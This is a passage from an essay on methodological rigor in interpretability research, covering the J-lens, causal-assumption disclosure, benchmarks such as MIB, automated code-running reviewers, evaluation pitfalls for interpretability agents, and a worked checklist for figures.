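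The J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers when the tester kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in its matrix, but this was misleading because only nine different tokens ever came first across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. A list of tokens ranked only by frequency would have been a useful baseline, though looking at the top tokens was enough to reveal the problem. It matters less for Anthropic's main lens comparison, which looked for specific words such as "spider", because a lens biased towards commas would do badly on those.

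Replications can also contain errors that are hard to notice. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* warns that recording a layer's input instead of its output produces the lens for the neighbouring layer. That lens still has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published one, so the mistake can look like noise. It would barely affect a claim about the middle of the model but could shift a claim about an exact layer.

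### How does the lens compare with random and PCA directions?

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, examined which directions the averaging favours. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they show that

$$\lVert J_\ell v \rVert = \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v).$$

The last factor, $a$, is the average size of the effect that a small push along $v$ has on the final layer. The other two range from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent that effect is across contexts ($\rho_c$) and across later token positions ($\rho_\tau$). If a direction raises the logit of "yes" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the rest, its average effect is zero, so the J-lens would miss it even though it affects every answer.

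The formula doesn't include the variance along a direction, and Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens favours can explain arbitrarily little or much of the variance. The small share of variance in J-space is therefore compatible with their theory, but it isn't evidence that those directions are special, so that evidence has to come from the swaps.

The paper also compared the J-lens's leading directions with random ones and with those from PCA and two methods designed for data that change over time. The comparison used held-out text and four open models. The J-lens directions were consistently more coherent than random ones in all four. PCA came closer to the J-lens on effect size, and in Qwen3-14B it matched the J-lens after the fifth direction. That match is hard to see in the main figure, which averages each baseline over the four models and smooths the curves, but the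 text reports it and an appendix plots each model separately.

Gurnee and colleagues report that MLP blocks in the workspace layers amplify J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions. Those random directions are spread evenly over the whole space, so they are the weak kind of baseline discussed earlier. The PCA result suggests also comparing J-lens vectors with PCA directions, which would show how much of the tenfold difference is specific to the lens. Ostrow and colleagues' results don't answer this because they measured the effect on the final layer, not on the next MLP block. They also studied one layer per model and tested the main directions of the lens's matrix, whereas J-space consists of combinations of token vectors.

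### Which claims depend on presentation?

The claim least dependent on presentation is that Claude represents some unspoken reasoning steps in a form researchers can read and change. It rests on counts of changed answers in three Claude models. Swaps along logit-lens directions also work, though less often. The translation results on Qwen suggest that such representations aren't unique to Claude, but open models still provide little evidence of them in multi-step reasoning.

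The workspace's compact, sharply bounded appearance depends on how the researchers measured and plotted it. The boundaries would look more gradual if every layer were plotted, and Qwen may have several overlapping bands. The 6–7% figure would change if the decomposition allowed more vectors. Asking a model to focus on a concept would show only a modest effect if the baseline were a prompt that merely mentions the concept.

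Selectivity is harder to classify. The language swaps in Sonnet are strong evidence for it and involve little processing, but they cover only eight passages, and the attempt to reproduce them in small models failed. To resolve this, researchers would need to run the same swaps on a large open model, with random controls for each task, rather than change the figures.

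## Which reporting rules would prevent overclaiming, and what do they cost?

Outside researchers could test parts of Anthropic's workspace paper because the company had released code and prompts and sent some of them a draft. Other teams found many of the other problems described above only because they happened to rerun an analysis or try a different baseline. Several recent proposals would make such checks routine. Each proposal would catch different errors, so a field that adopted only one could still publish mistakes that another would have caught.

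| Rule | Error it would catch | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State the assumptions behind causal claims | Treating a real effect as proof of one particular mechanism | Boilerplate |
| Report findings as estimates and test them against alternatives | Effects no larger than noise, or no larger than in a random network | Extra runs, and hard choices about which alternatives to test |
| Fix pass marks before the analysis | Redefining success after seeing the results | Marks may be arbitrary or too easy |
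| Re-run the code during review | Hidden selection, and numbers the code doesn't produce | Hours of work per paper |
| Use a shared benchmark | A favourable choice of task, metric or reference point | Narrow tasks, and tuning to the test |
| Keep reviewing after publication | Errors that surface later, and claims that depend on them | Unpaid work with little prestige |

### Stating what a causal claim assumes

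When a patch changes a model's answer, it shows what happened in that run. To conclude that the patched component is the mechanism behind the behaviour, the researcher must assume things the run can't show, such as that the patch did not activate a second, normally idle pathway. Economists call these identification assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that every interpretability paper with a causal claim should disclose them.

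Under their rule, researchers would state in the abstract whether their claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. They would list their assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each. For every core assumption, they would give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it, and explain how the conclusion changes if the assumption fails. For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching does not activate parallel pathways, and that logit difference captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu point out that later work found patches that changed a model's behaviour through a direction the behaviour may not normally depend on. A high faithfulness score would not have revealed this.

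One audit examined ten papers, chosen to cover circuits, SAEs, probing and causal abstraction (matching a model's internals to a simple causal diagram). None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without stating what else had to be true, and three did so partly. One person classified all the papers.

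A second audit covered 30 papers and used two coders, who saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 had a dedicated section, but because the coders didn't see the main text, this means only that no abstract mentioned one. The coders agreed on 57% of papers about how much the authors had disclosed. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.26, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement. Either 19 or 26 papers used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement supports their rule, because clear disclosures would be easy to code, but it could also mean that their categories are vague.

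The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts, since a causal conclusion needs its assumptions however many papers omit them. Some researchers may object that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. Lin and Liu reply that such papers can avoid the rule by describing their results without causal language. That would still reduce overclaiming if readers also drew the weaker conclusion. A bigger risk is that authors could paste in the same three assumptions every time, and Lin and Liu rely on reviewers to notice.

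### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks for more than disclosure. It treats an explanation as an estimate from limited data, much like a poll result. The researcher decides which questions about the model the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation to allow, and how to measure errors. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L(e) = \text{average over questions } q \text{ of } D\big(\text{model's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q\big),$$

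where $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. The researcher reports the error that remains for the best explanation, the uncertainty, the result of the same analysis on a control such as a randomized network, and any other explanations that fit equally well.

Suppose two attention heads can each produce the right answer on their own. A circuit with only head A and one with only head B are both 100% faithful and equally small, and testing them on more prompts won't separate them. A search that returns only one will make the behaviour look more localized than it is. The paper recommends reporting both circuits or asking a richer question, such as what happens when both heads are disabled at once.

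The rule can require little extra computing, because researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling stored activations. Authors don't need to use the formula, as long as they can state their questions, allowed explanations and error measure. They could still choose questions that favour their own explanation, but readers would be able to see that choice.

Barez and colleagues propose a similar protocol with five scores. The scores measure whether importance scores match the effects of real interventions; how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for; how stable the finding is; whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific; and whether the explanation helps people. Researchers would report all five, including the unfavourable ones.

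Even the detailed protocol from Barez and colleagues can allow overclaiming. One of its scores, coverage, is the share of prompts on which an intervention has at least some minimum effect, in either direction. In the earlier steering example, six prompts moved by +2 and four by −1, so coverage with a minimum of 0.5 would be 100%. They acknowledge that thresholds like this minimum may lack a theoretical basis, and that the full protocol may require too many resources for large studies.

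### Pass marks set before the analysis

A researcher who decides in advance what counts as success can't quietly lower the standard later. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four such criteria for a complete description of a tiny transformer, with about 104,000 parameters, that checks nested brackets. The KL divergence between the description's output and the model's had to be below 0.0001, and the largest mean squared error in the weights below 0.001. The predicted effects of patching components and of removing them each had to correlate above 0.99 with the measured effects.

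The output test missed its target by 74%, and McCann reports it as a miss. The other three tests could hardly fail. The description was a rewritten version of the trained model, so its weights matched automatically. The predictions came from integrated gradients, which in this setup equals the measured effect apart from rounding. McCann says these passes are only sanity checks.

The original plan used a less compute-intensive gradient estimate to predict the effects of patching. Across five training runs, its correlation with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to +0.59, so McCann replaced it. There were good technical reasons for the change, but the description had been failing the original test and could not fail the new one, while the pass mark stayed at 0.99. A plan therefore has to fix the test procedure as well as the pass mark, and it should name a plausible wrong explanation that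 would fail the test.

The tests became informative when McCann applied them to separately trained copies of the model and they failed, with correlations of only 0.52–0.69. That failure led to the paper's main finding that the copies hold similar information in rotated coordinates.

### Running the code

Reviewers usually judge a paper by its text. For *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI reviewing agent that also runs the code. They tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research: ten attempts by AI agents to repeat published work, ten answers by AI agents to open questions, and ten code repositories written by people. The agent filled in yes-or-no checklists on whether the claims matched the evidence, the results could be reproduced, and the findings held for new models or data.

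The agent's judgments agreed with those of human experts more than 80% of the time. Agreement fell to about 45% when the agent could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. The agent caught 67 of the 87 problems the experts found and reported 51 that they had missed. The experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project.

In one project, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's logits and the full model's, but a re-run gave 0.72. The agent had calculated the original number on only some of the examples, which a reader of the report could not have known. This hidden selection made the result look worse, but re-running the analysis would also catch selection that made a result look better.

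More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. That is a poor guide to how often published findings are wrong, because two thirds of the projects were AI-generated and many failures came from missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape. The scoring was also strict, since Bai and colleagues ran the reviewer three times and counted a check as failed if any run failed it. If each run wrongly fails a sound item 5% of the time, and the runs are independent, at least one of the three will fail it about 14% of the time. Each project had only one expert, drawn from three of the paper's own authors, so we can't tell from the study how often two experts would have agreed.

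Rerunning a paper's code is better at catching wrong numbers than misleading plots. If the code divides every curve by its own maximum, rerunning it will reproduce the published figure exactly, with the differences in peak height still hidden.

### When the answer key is a published paper

Another way to test an automated researcher is to check whether it reaches the same conclusions as published work. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each one does. A second language model compared its answers with the human experts' explanations. The agent seemed competitive, but the comparison had several weaknesses.

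The experts' labels were sometimes doubtful. One attention head in Pythia-160M was supposed to attend to the previous token, but on 150 passages of ordinary text, it gave that token the most attention only 42% of the time. Comparing final answers also doesn't measure how the system reached them. The agent designed its own follow-up experiments, yet it scored about the same as a simpler version that received a fixed set of results and answered once.

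Claude had also memorized at least one of the answers, since it could list the heads in the indirect-object circuit and their roles without running any experiments. Haklay and colleagues then mixed scrambled results into the experimental evidence for that task. Accuracy barely changed until the scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply. The drop shows that the agent used the evidence, but the steady accuracy before it could reflect either memory or an ability to interpret noisy evidence correctly.

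Memorization could affect automated review too. Bai and colleagues hide the original report from the agent that repeats the experiments, but that doesn't help if the model saw the result in training. Memorization should matter less for a number produced by running code than for a judgment about what the number means.

To avoid relying on experts' labels, Haklay and colleagues propose swapping the weights of two attention heads. If the heads do the same job, the model's output should hardly change. They used this test to score how well a grouping of heads fits the model, on a scale from −1 to 1. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings between 0.02 and 0.21. The 0.02 could mean that the experts grouped those heads badly or that the swap test doesn't detect what the heads have in common, and there is no known correct grouping to check against.

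### What a shared benchmark fixes

A benchmark leaves researchers fewer choices to make. Mueller and colleagues chose MIB's tasks, corrupted prompts and reference points, and kept one test set private so that nobody could tune a method on it. For the indirect-object task, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

MIB's average score (CPR) and average distance from 1 (CMD) cover circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit containing a share $k$ of the connections, they are

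$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are both areas on a plot of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better for CPR, and 0 is best for CMD. Because each area covers a range of circuit sizes, a researcher can't pick the one size at which a method looks good.

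If a method's circuits recover nothing at any size up to half the connections, and everything only when the circuit is the whole model, its CMD is 0.75, with 0.5 from the first half of the range and 0.25 from the second. Random circuits in GPT-2 small also scored 0.75 on the indirect-object task, while the best method scored 0.02.

The area gives little weight to small circuits, which people usually want. A method that recovers nothing with up to 10% of the connections and everything with 20% or more would still have a CMD of only 0.15. This is easy to miss in the paper's illustration of the two scores, because the size axis is logarithmic and circuits with up to 10% of the connections take up two thirds of the width.

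MIB also shows why a best-layer score isn't enough. One of its tests swaps part of an activation between two multiple-choice prompts and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. In Gemma 2 2B, swapping the directions learned by distributed alignment search scored 100% at its best layer, and so did swapping the whole activation. Averaged over layers, the learned directions scored 95% and the whole activation 62%.

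The main weakness of such benchmarks is that nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so Mueller and colleagues included a model trained to contain a known circuit. Patching each connection exactly had given the best CMD on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, but it scored only 0.28 at identifying the known circuit's connections, where 1 is perfect and random circuits scored 0.44. The researchers suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow, or that testing connections one at a time misses interactions between them. A result from one specially trained model isn't enough to determine which scores to trust, but it shows that a good faithfulness score doesn't guarantee the right circuit.

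Benchmarks also encourage researchers to tune their methods to them. Scores above 1 can raise CPR, as the dispute over Matryoshka Attribution showed. Mueller and colleagues warn that studying the same few tasks encourages progress on those tasks alone, so they included two rarely studied tasks.

### Reviewing after publication

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, begin with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of how a network performs the same task. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods ruled out a direct comparison. Peer review was unlikely to find this because it happens once and covers only one paper.

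One proposal is an online platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and small corrections, and keep commenting on a paper for as long as it matters. Each claim would link to its evidence and assumptions, down to a particular plot. If an assumption turned out to be false, the platform would mark down every claim that relied on it and alert the people following those claims. Recurring points would become guidelines that the community could revise, such as reporting results on random or complete data instead of chosen examples.

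Checking other people's work takes time and does little for a career. Lan and colleagues hope public portfolios of reviews will change that, but their platform had no users when they published. They also expect the objection that a steering method needs no audit if it works. They reply that someone still has to define what "works" means. The steering results in earlier sections support this, since the same method could look strong on multiple-choice questions and weak in free text.

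Informal versions of this process already work. The mistaken comparison between clustering and SAEs was corrected on a forum after another researcher failed to reproduce it. Park and colleagues' later paper on concept geometry includes controls that address many of the criticisms raised in forum posts. These cases suggest that continued review helps but does not require a new platform. Lan and colleagues answer that such comments are scattered and easily lost.

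### Is there evidence that rules improve practice?

There is more evidence that these checks find errors than that requiring them reduces errors. Lan and colleagues cite reporting standards for gene-expression experiments, a system for grading medical evidence, and coding rules for safety-critical software as precedents. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points to psychology, where researchers responded to the replication crisis by using larger samples and registering analyses in advance. Lin and Liu cite economics, where researchers routinely state their assumptions in causal studies. These sources present the reforms as examples to follow but don't give figures for how much each one reduced false or exaggerated claims.

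In Lin and Liu's second audit, only 2 of 7 activation patching papers used a score in place of assumptions under the stricter coding, compared with all 6 SAE papers. Lin and Liu attribute the difference to earlier studies of how patching can mislead. That is plausible, but the samples are tiny, the data come from abstracts, and the research area with the lowest rate was singled out after the fact. A conference could get better evidence by requiring a checklist for a random half of its interpretability submissions, then asking reviewers who don't know which papers had the checklist to compare the claims with the data.

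### Room for exploration

Strict rules could also do harm if researchers are measuring the wrong thing. Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Anthropic, March 2024) that interpretability is too young to rely heavily on summary numbers. Researchers don't yet know which hypotheses to test, and they can measure a score carefully, with error bars, even though it doesn't track the property it is supposed to represent. Olah and Jermyn's own team thought a change to SAE training looked promising based on summary statistics, but found that the numbers had misled them when they looked at the features themselves.

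One suggestion is to look for structure so detailed that it can't be noise or a product of the measurement. Robert Hooke's observation of cells through a microscope, for example, would have been convincing even if he had first examined hundreds of dull samples and never mentioned them.

Ruling out the measurement as the source of apparent structure is the hard part. Olah and Jermyn note that some saliency maps look highly structured mainly because the original image is. Similarly, random walks can trace smooth curves under PCA, and random vectors can form neat polytopes. A random control is often the quickest way to check for this, so exploratory work needs one as much as other work does.

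Most of the proposals leave room for exploratory work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses, and Lan and colleagues want only minimal guidelines, partly because passing a checklist can make a study seem more rigorous than it is. The exemption makes sense if exempt papers present their findings as hypotheses.

### A checklist for figures, applied to one

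The rules above apply to whole papers, but a shorter checklist can catch many of the problems in a single figure. In an invented example, a team tests a steering vector meant to make a chat model admit when it is unsure. The team tries 32 layers and seven strengths on 50 prompts, and measures the logit difference between a hedged answer and a confident one. The published figure shows one smooth curve rising to 1, with the caption "Layer 14 controls whether the model admits uncertainty."

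| What to show | Original figure | Revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| Raw values beside normalized ones | Curve divided by its own maximum | Average logit difference rises from −1.0 to +0.4 |
| Reference points | Given only in an appendix | 0 is the unsteered model and 1 is the model when told to admit uncertainty (+2.5), so steering scores 0.40 |
| More than one metric | Logit difference | Also the share of free-text answers that are hedged and coherent, which rises from 20% to 38% |
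| All layers | Layer 14 | All 32, with layers 11 to 18 almost equally effective |
| Selection on held-out data | Same 50 prompts used to choose the layer and report a change of 1.9 | Change of 1.4 on 200 new prompts |
| Spread across prompts | Average only | One dot per prompt, with 44 of 200 moving the wrong way |
| Random control | None | Largest change from 100 random vectors is 0.5 |
| Strongest simple rival | None | A one-sentence instruction gives 71% hedged, coherent answers |

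The revised caption could read, "Steering at layer 14 made hedged answers more likely on 78% of new prompts, and nearby layers worked about as well. A one-sentence instruction had a larger effect." This version still reports the effect, which is clearly larger than that of the random vectors, but drops the word "controls" and the claim that layer 14 is special.

The original search took 11,200 runs of the model (32 layers × 7 strengths × 50 prompts). Testing the chosen layer on 200 new prompts at all seven strengths adds 1,400. The 100 random vectors add 20,000 at a single strength, more than everything else combined. Using 20 vectors would cut that to 4,000, and the smallest possible p-value would still be just under 0.05. Measuring the instruction's effect on the logit difference takes only 200 runs, but free-text answers take longer to generate and someone has to score them. A team that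 recommends steering as a practical tool should add the instruction first. The random vectors matter more if the claim is about what the vector represents.
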